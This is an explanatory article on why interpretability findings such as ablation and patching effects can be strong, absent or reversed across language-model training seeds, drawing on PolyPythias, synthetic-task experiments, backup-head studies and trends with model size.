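# How language-model mechanisms differ between training seeds, and how to report a causal effect whose sign varies

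## Seeds, mechanisms and causal effects

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers look for a mechanism, meaning a set of components or a direction in the space of the model's activations that produces a given behaviour. They test a candidate mechanism by changing it and measuring the effect on the output. But training is partly random, so a second language model trained the same way may acquire the same skill through a different mechanism.

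In an invented example, a laboratory trains six models that differ only in their random seed. All six are equally good at completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the first model, the researchers find a component that seems to suppress the wrong name, John. They switch off that component and its closest match in each of the other five, and record how much the preference for the right name changes. The changes are −1.4, −1.1, −0.9, 0.0, +0.1 and +0.7. The behaviour weakens in three models, hardly changes in two and strengthens in one. The average change is −0.43, which is not close to the result for any of the models. A team that trained only one model would have published opposite mechanisms depending on whether it was the first or the sixth. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, measured opposite effects in real small models that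 all reached at least 99.9 percent accuracy.

### What a seed fixes

Computers draw "random" numbers from a deterministic generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. In language-model training, the generator usually sets the initial value of every weight and the order of the training text. The architecture, the body of text, the number of training steps, and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) stay the same from seed to seed. A run is one model trained from one seed. Training can repeat exactly when the seed and set-up are unchanged, and Liao and Liang got bit-identical results when they reran a seed. A new seed changes both the initial weights and the text used in the first step, and every later step builds on that difference.

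The seed also matters in fine-tuning, where training starts from a finished model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning, the seed determined only the initial values of some small added matrices and the order of the data. The benchmark was fixed and the models always gave their most probable answer, so any spread in scores came from training. Training variance was roughly twice the sampling variance, and an error bar from a single run covers only the sampling variance.

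### Components and interventions

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it, so it holds all the information about that position that later layers can use.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer has several, and each head has its own query, key and value matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the value matrix determines what information it takes from them. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied a 14-million-parameter model in which one layer 3 head placed on average 0.76 of its attention from an ambiguous noun, such as "lamb", on the word that settled its meaning, such as "marinated". When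 they disabled the heads they had singled out, the model became worse at telling the senses apart. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that heads were much less stable across retrained models than the residual stream, and less stable in deeper models.

To measure an effect, researchers need an output score, such as the difference between two tokens' logits. A logit is the number a model assigns to each possible next token. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities, also called the log-odds of one against the other. At zero, the two tokens are equally probable, and at +1, the first is about 2.7 times as probable as the second. An intervention is a change to the model's activations or input, and its effect is the score after the change minus the score before it.

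Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, measured performance on the Mary-and-John task. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of openly released models with copies, called checkpoints, saved throughout training. In the finished 160M model (160 million parameters), the average score for the right name against the wrong one was +3.790, which corresponds to odds of about 44 to 1. Early in training, at step 2,000 of 143,000, it was −0.753, meaning the model scored the wrong name higher on average.

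**Ablation** removes a component's contribution. A researcher can set the component's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many prompts, which removes only the part specific to the current prompt. Dahiya and Blondin used the average to ablate the head that most suppressed the wrong name in the finished model. The score fell by 2.66 (an effect of −2.66), and the odds shrank by a factor of about 14. The model still preferred the right name on 78 percent of prompts, so other components evidently contributed too.

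**Activation patching** replaces an activation with one from a different prompt. Dahiya and Blondin ran the model on a sentence with "Alice" in place of the second "John", copied the residual stream at that position in three middle layers, and put it into the original sentence. At step 2,000 the patch raised the score from −0.753 to +0.200, an effect of +0.953. A random vector of the same size had an effect of +0.920, so the gain came almost entirely from destroying the old information, not from adding the new name. In the finished model the same patch had an effect of −4.123. Because the effect depends on the checkpoint, comparisons between seeds need to hold the checkpoint fixed.

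**Steering** adds a vector to the residual stream to push it in a chosen direction. If a score of +0.5 becomes +1.3 when a researcher adds the vector and −0.2 when the researcher subtracts it, the effects are +0.8 and −0.7. *Many Are My Names* (2026) favours steering over ablation where several components carry the same information, since removing one of them can leave the behaviour intact. But steering supports a weaker conclusion, because showing that a direction can change the behaviour is not yet evidence that the model relies on that direction when no vector is added.

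**A minimal input edit** changes as little of the text as possible and leaves the model's internals alone. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second mention of the repeated name with a third name. The effect was +0.456 early in training and −4.076 at the end. Liao and Liang used a stricter edit that swaps how often two competing answers occur in a document but keeps the correct answer, its position and the document's length the same. Such edits show what a model responds to, but not where in the model the response occurs.

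### One effect, one run, one target

When a researcher searches 144 heads and picks the one with the largest effect, part of that effect's size will be luck. The researcher therefore needs to measure the effect on held-out targets. A target is an item on which the researcher measures the effect, such as a word, a fact, a family of prompts or a behaviour. It is held out if the researcher did not use it to find or tune the mechanism. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), for example, selected five heads on one set of data, measured them again on another, and compared the result with 1,000 draws of control heads. The five heads' average effect clearly exceeded that of the controls.

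We write y(m, s, t) for the effect in a model of size m, trained from seed s, on held-out target t. If ablating a head in the 160M run with seed 3 lowers the score for "Mary" by 1.2, then y(160M, 3, Mary) = −1.2. Averaging over all the targets in one run gives the seed-level mean, ȳ(m, s).

The targets sit inside runs. All the effects from seed 3 pass through the same set of weights, and whatever is peculiar to those weights touches all of them. A simple model makes this explicit:

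y(m, s, t) = μ(m) + a(m, s) + e(m, s, t)

Here μ(m) is the average effect over all the runs that the recipe could produce at that size, a(m, s) is the amount by which run s departs from it, and e(m, s, t) is what remains for the single target, measurement noise included. With S runs and T targets in each, and independent departures, the variance of the overall average is

σ²(a)/S + σ²(e)/(S × T)

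More targets shrink only the second term. Suppose that runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 and targets within a run with a standard deviation of 1.0. A researcher who measures 400 targets in one run and treats them as independent evidence about the recipe will report a standard error of 0.05. The true figure is about 0.50. The same 400 measurements, spread over ten runs with 40 targets each, bring it down to about 0.17. (If all runs share one list of targets, a target that is unusual in every run adds a third term, which more runs do not reduce.)

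Liao and Liang tested 400 documents per training run, but they treat the run, not the document, as the unit of replication. Testing more documents on a run would have given them more information only about that run.

### PolyPythias

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so for a long time few researchers could compare many runs of the same recipe. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to the existing Pythia model at each of five sizes. This gives ten runs per size and fifty in all, each with 154 checkpoints.

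| Size | Layers | Width of residual stream | Heads per layer | Heads in all | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 8 | 48 | 10 |
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 48 | 10 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 144 | 10 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 384 | 10 |

The new runs share the original code, hyperparameters and corpus, a 300-billion-token English collection called the Pile. The seed changes the initial weights and what van der Wal and colleagues call batch composition. They avoid the term "data order" because the software shuffles whole documents before packing them into training sequences, so each seed cuts and joins the same documents differently. Six further runs at 160M separate these two sources of variation. Three change only the data order and three only the initial weights, according to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*.

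Before 27 February 2026, the download address for the original 14M model, which serves as seed 0, held a model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, according to a correction on the page for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M*. Anyone who used that model as a tenth seed changed the training data as well as the seed. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection also lists a deduplicated model as seed 0 at 31M, so the nine numbered seeds make a cleaner comparison at both sizes.

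Van der Wal and colleagues found training largely stable across seeds. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests and improved over similar stretches of training. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic information such as parts of speech from the models' activations, and the probe results changed in much the same way during every run.

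Agreement on individual questions was lower. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. κ peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, perhaps because all the models began with the same wrong default answer, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, a κ of 0.5 means that they choose the same option on 62.5 percent of questions. Models with similar total scores can therefore disagree on many questions.

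Seeds 3 and 4 at 410M were the only runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and the only ones whose training loss spiked suddenly. Van der Wal and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that sorts each checkpoint into one of five states by properties of its weights. The stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers fell back to earlier ones. A regression on the time spent in each state gave coefficients of −0.57 for seed 3 and −2.80 for seed 4, against +0.29 to +0.49 for the other eight. However, reliably predicting final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Researchers who study the 410M models should decide whether to include these two runs before measuring any effect in them.

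All these findings concern test scores, probes and summary statistics of the weights. They don't show whether the same components perform the same function in each run, and van der Wal and colleagues leave the question of how circuits form in each seed to later research.

Whether a mechanism differs between training runs depends on how finely one describes it. In two GPT-2 models from separate training runs, Dahiya and Blondin found that different heads suppressed the repeated name, although ablating them weakened the behaviour in both. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports a similar result for heads that attend to the previous token, which appeared at about the same point in training across seeds but in varying places in the network. A claim that some head performs a particular job might therefore hold across seeds even when a claim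 about head 9 of layer 8 does not.

If the mechanism differs between seeds, what can be claimed about the training recipe is a separate question. Even a perfect account of ten runs would not answer it, because the recipe can produce any number of runs that nobody has trained. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit analysis studies a single model, and that research across seeds implicitly treats seed-specific details as noise to average away. Averaging does little harm when every run has an effect of the same sign and roughly the same size. In the six invented models, it would hide the most important finding, that the same intervention helps one model and harms three.

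## Why a mechanism can be strong, absent or reversed in another run

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a penalty that depends on the model's predictions. If two mechanisms give the same predictions on every training document, they have the same loss, so how much of each a model learns in a given run depends on chance. An intervention that separates the two can then have a large effect in one run, none in another and the opposite effect in a third.

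### Two cues that always agree

Suppose that a document gives the colour of a box as red several times and later, once, as blue. The model has to report the current colour. Two cues favour blue: it is the more recent value and also the rarer one. Let the model's log-odds for the newer value over the older one be

z = a × r + b × q

The cue r is +1 when the newer value comes last. The cue q is +1 when the newer value is the rarer of the two and −1 when it is the more common. The model learns the weights a and b. Both cues equal +1 in every training document, so z = a + b. The loss on a document is log(1 + e^(−z)), so it depends only on the sum a + b.

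Suppose training stops when the sum reaches 4. A researcher edits a document so that the old value becomes the rarer one, while the new value still comes last. This changes the cue q from +1 to −1 and the log-odds from a + b to a − b, so the effect, measured as a shift towards the old value, is 2b.

| a | b | Training loss | Log-odds after the edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.018 | −2 | +6 |
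| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | +4 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.018 | +6 | −2 |

The first model relies mostly on rarity, and after the edit it gives the wrong answer. The second model doesn't use rarity. In the third, rarity counts slightly against a value, so the edit increases the model's confidence in the right answer. Testing on ordinary documents can't distinguish the three models, because the cues agree there too.

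In this toy model, the difference between runs comes from their initial weights. The loss responds equally to a and b, so each step of plain gradient descent adds the same amount to both, and a − b keeps its initial value throughout training. A run that starts with a − b = −2 ends at (1, 3), and one that starts with a − b = 6 ends at (5, −1). Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, would remove this difference. It favours (2, 2) among the pairs that add up to 4, so every run would end with an effect near +4. In a real network, which has millions of weights between the cues and the output, weight decay does not reliably remove the difference between runs.

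### The same two cues in trained models

Liao and Liang built a synthetic language with this property and trained 75 transformers on it, each with 26 million parameters and weight decay. Each document is a list of statements that assign values to attributes of entities, and it ends with a query about one of those attributes. The correct answer is the attribute's latest value. Since the old value appears several times and the new value once, "take the latest" and "take the rarest" give the same answer in every document. They varied the number of copies of the old value (3, 5, 8, 12 or 16) and the typical distance from the update to the query (2, 3, 5, 8 or 16 statements), and trained three seeds for each of the 25 combinations.

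Their edit keeps the earliest copy of the old value and changes the other copies to the new value, so three reds and one blue become one red and three blues, and the last statement still gives blue. As in the toy model, the effect is the shift in log-odds towards the old value. It is positive in a model that favours rare values, zero in one that uses only recency, and negative in one in which each repetition of a value makes that value more likely. When the researchers made the same edit to an entity the query was not about, the typical shift was at most 0.015.

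Their main measure is the sign fraction, the share of held-out documents on which the effect is positive. Although accuracy was at least 99.9 percent in every run, the sign fraction differed by more than 0.3 between seeds in 13 of the 25 settings, and in eight of those the seeds fell on different sides of 0.5. These six settings show the range:

| Copies of old value | Distance | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Range |
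|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.098 | 0.477 | 0.977 | 0.879 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.126 | 0.972 | 0.270 | 0.845 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.781 | 0.175 | 0.967 | 0.792 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.977 | 0.469 | 0.969 | 0.508 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.931 | 0.133 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.005 |

In the first row, separate binomial tests give p = 1 × 10⁻⁵⁴ for a negative effect in seed 0 and p = 5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ for a positive effect in seed 2, so either run alone would have looked conclusive.

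The largest positive effects are much larger than the largest negative ones. Liao and Liang split each run's documents into two halves by how many copies of the old value they contained. In the first row of the table, seed 2 had median effects of +0.87 and +1.49 in the two halves, seed 1 had −0.001 in both, and seed 0 had −0.015 and −0.041. An effect of −0.041 changes the odds by about 4 percent. In this one setting, the effect was therefore strong in one run, absent in another, and consistently but very slightly reversed in the third. Among all 75 finished runs, no median was below −0.09, while several were above +3. Liao and Liang leave open whether the negative runs have an opposite mechanism or merely lack a stable one. For finished models, the experiment is strong evidence that a mechanism can be present in one run and missing in another, but weaker evidence that it can be substantially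 reversed.

### What the training data did determine

Some results did replicate. In every seed, the models learned to look up the queried item earlier in training with more copies of the old value, at least up to 12 copies. Before learning lookup, they used a cruder shortcut, and the rate at which the loss falls peaks when they switch. Depending on the seed, the average time of this peak was 4,220 to 6,100 steps with 3 copies, 1,740 to 2,660 with 5, 740 to 1,180 with 8, and about 400 with 12 or 16.

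When Liao and Liang averaged the sign fraction over seeds and distances, it also rose with repetition, from 0.479 at 3 copies to 0.768 at 5, 0.858 at 8 and 0.962 at 12. It then fell to 0.879 at 16, almost entirely because of one seed. This ordering is less consistent than the one for timing, since only the rises from 3 to 5 and from 8 to 12 copies occurred in all three seeds. The direction of the effect depended on the run, but in 65 of the 75 runs, including runs with negative effects, documents with more copies tended to produce a larger effect in that run's direction.

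The proposed explanation is underspecification, meaning that several solutions fit the data and the training objective equally well. The loss separates looking up the answer from using the shortcut, because the shortcut gets most answers wrong, but it cannot separate recency from rarity. The evidence offered is a comparison of sources of variation in the sign fraction. Sampling different documents gives a standard error of at most 0.025, while the standard deviation across the later checkpoints of one run reaches 0.303. Doubling the length of the training schedule moved the sign fraction by 0.55 in one setting, and changing the seed moved it by 0.879 in another. The ranking is rough because it compares standard deviations with largest differences, but the gap between 0.025 and 0.879 is too wide for that to matter.

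In a more direct test, Liao and Liang looked for the direction in weight space that trades one rule for the other and found that the loss was nearly flat along it. But the loss was just as flat along the directions they built from seven other measurements, including two that the objective does constrain, so they draw no conclusion.

The training schedule is the main limitation. In three settings where lookup formed early under both schedules, doubling the length of training changed the sign fraction from 0.45 to 0.98, from 0.47 to 0.79 and from 0.58 to 0.54. Some of the spread between seeds may therefore come from runs that had not finished changing. In the widest setting, however, the spread did not shrink with more training. The average range across seeds was 0.882 from step 8,000 to step 12,000 and 0.884 from step 12,000 to step 16,000. The evidence also comes from only one synthetic language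 and one family of architectures. A more serious gap for the explanation is that the two cues agreed in all 25 settings, so the study did not test whether seeds settle on one sign when the cues sometimes disagree.

### Reading a mechanism before it has formed

The early shortcut was to copy whatever value stood a fixed number of tokens from the end of the document. This works for only one distance to the query, so with three equally likely distances it can be right at most a third of the time. In an extra set with only two copies of the old value, two models never progressed beyond this shortcut and reached 32.5 percent accuracy.

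When Liao and Liang applied their edit to models at this stage, the effects were often strongly negative. At the last measurement before lookup formed, the sign fraction was below 0.20 in 32 of the 75 runs and below 0.05 in 22. In one run with 16 copies and a distance of 2, the effect was −3.36 and only 1 percent of documents had a positive effect, yet all three seeds in that setting ended with mostly positive effects. These early reversals are many times larger than any in the finished models. They are not evidence about recency or rarity, because a model that cannot look up the queried item follows neither rule. The edit may sometimes have changed the token that the shortcut copied, but Liao and Liang could check this in only two settings and treat it as a conjecture.

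Training runs that use the same recipe reach each stage at different times. With 3 copies and a distance of 16, seed 0 had learned lookup by step 4,000 and seed 1 only by step 10,000. A comparison at step 6,000 would be between a model that looks up its answers and one that copies from a fixed position. The effect may be absent if the mechanism has not formed yet, and it is reversed if an earlier mechanism responds to the same intervention in the opposite way, as with Dahiya and Blondin's patch, whose effect had opposite signs early and late in training.

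The remedy is to test for the mechanism before measuring its effect. Liao and Liang required the model's accuracy to exceed 0.95 on values that repeat within a document, which it can predict only by matching entities and attributes. Overall accuracy would also have revealed most of the early cases, because it jumped to 1.000 when lookup formed.

Neither check is enough on its own. One run, with 3 copies and a distance of 3, passed the lookup test with a perfect score at step 5,000. Its sign fraction was 0.23 at step 6,000, 0.36 at 8,000, 0.34 at 10,000 and 0.86 at 12,000, and it finished at about 0.93. Accuracy was 1.000 throughout, and the loss showed no visible change when the sign flipped. A researcher who stopped this run at step 10,000 would have reported the opposite sign from one who stopped it at step 12,000.

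### Runs that settle on different rules

In the synthetic language, only the edit could distinguish the runs. In other cases the runs also behave differently, but only on inputs unlike the training data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could classify all of them by counting or by checking the nesting. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but the wrong order.

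The researchers trained models with 18 combinations of depth, number of heads and weight decay. For each combination, they paired each of five sets of initial weights with each of three data orders. All the models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings. On new strings, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90 percent, as the nesting rule requires. In the most extreme cases, changing only the initial weights or only the data order shifted accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. The two sources of randomness had effects of about the same size.

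Many of the models fell into distinct clusters, each with its own rule. Biderman and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such clusters, which tend to appear near the point where an ability first emerges, also differ in their internal mechanisms. Weight decay could change which rule a model learned. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without it, 18 judged the new strings by their first symbol alone, whereas all the one-layer models trained with it used the counting rule.

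Li and colleagues also found two kinds of attention head that track nesting. One kind attends to positions where the string has closed more parentheses than it has opened. The other attends either to those positions or to the remaining ones, depending on how the string ends. Models with either kind were more likely to follow the nesting rule. They then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy under the nesting rule fell in models with the first kind of head but rose in models with the second, so the second kind had been lowering that accuracy despite being associated with the rule.

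A team that finds "a head that tracks nesting" in one model and ablates its counterpart in another could thus get effects of opposite sign without making a mistake. But the 270 models differed in depth and weight decay as well as in seed, and the ablation results group them by type of head. The study shows that the seed can change the rule and that the type of head can change the sign, but not that changing the seed alone reverses the sign. An example of an absent effect comes from a further 79 models, which turned English statements into questions. One kind of head again predicted which rule a model would follow, but ablating it left the behaviour essentially unchanged.

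If a second run has learned a different rule, a mechanism that serves the first rule will most likely be missing. A reversal also requires a counterpart that pushes against the behaviour under study. The choice of held-out targets matters a good deal too. The ablation that changed accuracy so much on new strings lowered it by an average of only 0.6 percent on familiar ones, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that other components make up for the loss on familiar strings but not on new ones.

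### Backup components

Such compensation is well documented in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer changed its output and compensated for part of the effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backup components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, other components partly restored the contribution of many individual later-layer heads after ablation. The pattern held across model sizes and families, though the repair was usually incomplete.

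A simple sum shows how this bears on the sign. Let d be what a head contributes to the score and c the compensation that follows its removal. The measured effect of ablation is

effect = −d + c

With d = 1.0, compensation of 0.3 leaves an effect of −0.7, and compensation of 1.0 leaves none. Backup components can therefore explain a weakened or absent effect, but they explain a reversal to a positive effect only if they add back more than removing the head took away.

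The Mary-and-John task shows how large the compensation can be. In GPT-2 small, three heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changed the margin between the right name and the wrong one by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57, because eight other heads took over. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

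Backups are hard to find by testing one component at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every such measurement on the intact model, because removing either one changes nothing. Their method therefore measures each candidate u twice, before and after removing the set S of primary heads:

growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S in place

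An irrelevant component scores zero. A backup has little or no effect before the three original heads are removed and a larger one afterwards, so its score is positive. When the heads of GPT-2 small were ranked by this score, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, matched to the originals for depth and for the damage they caused, lowered the figure to 40 percent, which is no better than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

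Suppose the same head does the same job in two runs, but only the second run has a backup for it. Ablating the head alone has a large effect in the first run and almost none in the second. A researcher who happens to match the head in the first run to the dormant backup in the second will also find no effect there. In both cases the mechanism exists in both runs, and ablating the primary and backup heads together should bring the results closer. The claim that backups differ between seeds is an inference, because none of these three studies compares several seeds of one recipe. An intervention can also miss a mechanism that is present if the second run represents the same information along different internal axes, which is a matching problem.

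### Structures that recur across seeds

Separate runs still tend to find the same way of doing a task when it clearly lowers the loss. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four seeds of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They measured each head's susceptibility to many tokens in context, a number that shows whether the head's weights tend to make a given continuation more or less likely. This gave each token in context 16 numbers, one per head, and they drew a map that places tokens with similar numbers close together.

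In all four maps, word endings, numbers, spaces and repeated phrases occupied similar regions, which developed in a similar way during training. All four models also had an induction circuit, a group of heads that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, but different heads made up the circuit in different seeds. The researchers conclude that chance determines which head does what, while the architecture and the data partly determine the overall organisation.

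That conclusion is compatible with Liao and Liang's results. Text often repeats phrases, so a model that cannot continue them has a higher loss, just as the positional shortcut had a higher loss than lookup. In both studies, the seeds shared the structure that lowered the loss. The maps are limited evidence, though, because the model is very small, the method of drawing them can distort distances, and a similar map does not guarantee that an ablation would have the same effect in each seed.

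*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. It covers five separate training runs on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The researchers patched the outputs of the five most important heads and measured how much of the answer depended on them. The scores stayed high in all the runs, with standard deviations below 0.05, which the paper attributes to the task's strong constraints on any solution. These scores show that every run had heads of similar importance, but not that the runs used the same heads or the same algorithm.

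### Does the training objective favour one mechanism?

The mechanism varies in the cases where the loss does not distinguish between the candidates, and recurs where it does. A researcher can often check this before training or ablating anything, by writing each candidate as a rule, applying the rules to a sample of training documents and counting how often they disagree. Liao and Liang did this for 1,500 documents in each setting. "Take the latest" and "take the rarest" were both right every time. "Take the most common" was right in 0.1 to 31 percent of documents, and the best fixed position in 7 to 35 percent. The loss could therefore rule out the last two rules but not distinguish between the first two.

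Even rare disagreement can matter, as the toy model shows. Suppose that in 1 percent of training documents the newer value is also the more common one, and is still the right answer. On those documents the log-odds are a − b. The average loss for the pair (1, 3) more than doubles, from 0.018 to 0.039, so training now pushes strongly against reliance on rarity. The losses remain almost equal for (4, 0), which gives no effect, and (5, −1), which gives a reversed one, at 0.0181 and 0.0180. A few informative documents can therefore rule out a strong mechanism but barely affect the choice between an absent and a weakly reversed one.

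If the rules disagree often and the effect still varies between seeds, the first things to check are the checkpoint and the backup heads. Measuring later in training, or removing the primary and backup heads together, should then reduce the variation. If the rules never disagree, the data give no reason to expect one sign over the other, and only more runs can show how often each sign occurs.

In natural text, a researcher can rarely write the rules down exactly, and counting disagreements between them may be impossible. The researcher can instead add documents in which the cues disagree, retrain several seeds with and without them, and compare how much the effects vary across seeds. If underspecification caused the variation, the effects should vary less across the seeds trained with the added documents. Liao and Liang's design lacks this comparison.

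## How model size changes the differences between runs

Across runs of the same training recipe, larger models make more similar predictions, but their individual components are not clearly more alike. In a study of 1,210 small models, attention heads in the middle layers matched less well between runs in deeper models. Size can also change how many runs acquire a mechanism, so the variation between runs may rise before it falls as models grow.

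Single runs can suggest a size trend that isn't there. Dahiya and Blondin cite Tigges and colleagues (2024) for tracking task circuits across training and model size, and their own measurements show why such comparisons need several runs at each size. They picked out the heads that favoured the repeated name early in training and ablated them. This raised the score for the right name by 0.804 in the official 160M Pythia model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. In a second 160M model, trained separately with the same architecture, the increase was only 0.180. This is smaller than in either of the larger models, so the apparent decline with size depends on which 160M run is used.

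### Predictions become more similar

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared PolyPythias runs at all five sizes, from 14M to 410M. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

The sum runs over every possible next token w. Suppose one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.51, and it would be 0 if the models agreed exactly. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of models from five seeds and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The average went through four phases during training:

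| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | State of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | All tokens are about equally probable |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Predictions follow overall word frequency |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Models begin to use context |
| From 2,000 | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models | Models get better at using earlier text |

In the third phase, runs with different seeds diverged even though every model's loss was falling. All the models were approaching the distribution of the training text, but in different ways. Size mattered most in the fourth phase, when runs of the larger models became more similar again. Runs of the smallest models hardly did, and they finished about as far apart as they had been before training, when they were similar only because none of them had learned anything.

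Agreement between seeds varied widely by word, which the average does not show. Seeds agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the start. Comparisons between model sizes therefore need to use the same targets at every size, since a list with many rare nouns would show more variation than a list of common words. The text sample was small, but the phases also appeared on BLiMP, a test in which models choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence.

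A second comparison of PolyPythias runs also suggests that larger models differ less between runs. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) measured how far each model's predictions were from those of another run and from the actual frequencies of next tokens in the training data. The average difference between runs was larger than the average difference from the data at 70M, but smaller at the two larger sizes. Larger models also tend to be closer to the data, so the difference between runs must have shrunk by more than the difference from the data.

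### Total attention becomes more similar

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how much attention a model pays to each token of a document. They weighted each head's attention to a token by the size of what the head writes from that token, then summed over all the heads to get a profile of the document with one number per token. After removing the effect of a token's position, they calculated the rank correlation between each run's profile and the average profile of the other nine runs of the same size, over 850 documents.

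| Size | Heads in all | Agreement with the other nine runs |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 24 | 0.781 |
| 31M | 48 | 0.867 |
| 70M | 48 | 0.914 |
| 160M | 144 | 0.949 |
| 410M | 384 | 0.942 |

Agreement rises with model size up to 160M and then levels off. The slight fall at 410M might come from seeds 3 and 4, whose training was unstable. Comparing a run with an average of nine runs gives higher agreement than comparing two individual runs, because averaging removes what is peculiar to each run. At 410M, the agreement between two individual runs is 0.900.

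This is good evidence that larger models draw on the same words in a document, but weak evidence that they use the same mechanism to do so. Maiorca and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about smoothness and distance, two models with nearly the same predictions must also depend on each input token to a similar degree. The attention profile approximates that dependence, so the rising agreement may largely follow from the similarity in predictions.

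They also measured the dependence in Mamba models, which have no attention heads. It correlated with the average attention profile of 67 other models at 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the one transformer they tested in the same way. A similar profile therefore cannot show that two runs use corresponding heads, because models without heads match the average almost as well as that transformer does.

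### Single heads do not follow the same trend

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares individual heads directly in 26 architectures. Twenty-four of them have 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs (the blocks of ordinary neurons that usually follow attention), and were trained with one of two algorithms. Each of these has 50 runs. The other two are versions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and have five runs each.

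The stability of a head is a number that the researchers calculate in four steps:

1. They give two runs the same prompt and compare the head's attention pattern in the first run with the pattern of every head in the same layer of the second. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional patterns and 0 for patterns with no overlap.
2. They average each similarity over 100 prompts.
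3. They keep the highest average, which identifies the head's best match in the second run.
4. They repeat this for all the other runs and average the best-match scores.

For example, if a head's best matches in two other runs score 0.90 and 0.70, its stability is 0.80. A matching head can have a different number, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.

In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the first and last layers generally had close matches in other runs, and heads in between did not. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. It was largest in the 8- and 12-layer models, where the least stable layer lay 40 to 80 percent of the way through the network. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly.

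The 12-layer models had different training data and only five runs, so comparing the models with 2, 4 and 8 layers is the cleaner test of depth. All of these models are smaller than the 160M Pythia model. Within a single run, heads in the middle layers were the least like one another. If all the heads in a layer attend in much the same way, any of them will have a close match in another run. So some of the dip in scores in the middle layers may reflect how specialised the heads are there, and a score near 1 in the first layer doesn't prove that each head has a true counterpart.

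The unstable heads can matter a good deal. The researchers ablated every head in one run of each architecture and compared the damage with the head's stability. In later layers, less stable heads tended to be more important, although the correlations were small and noisy. Because only one run of each architecture was ablated, the results don't show whether matched heads in different runs have effects of the same sign.

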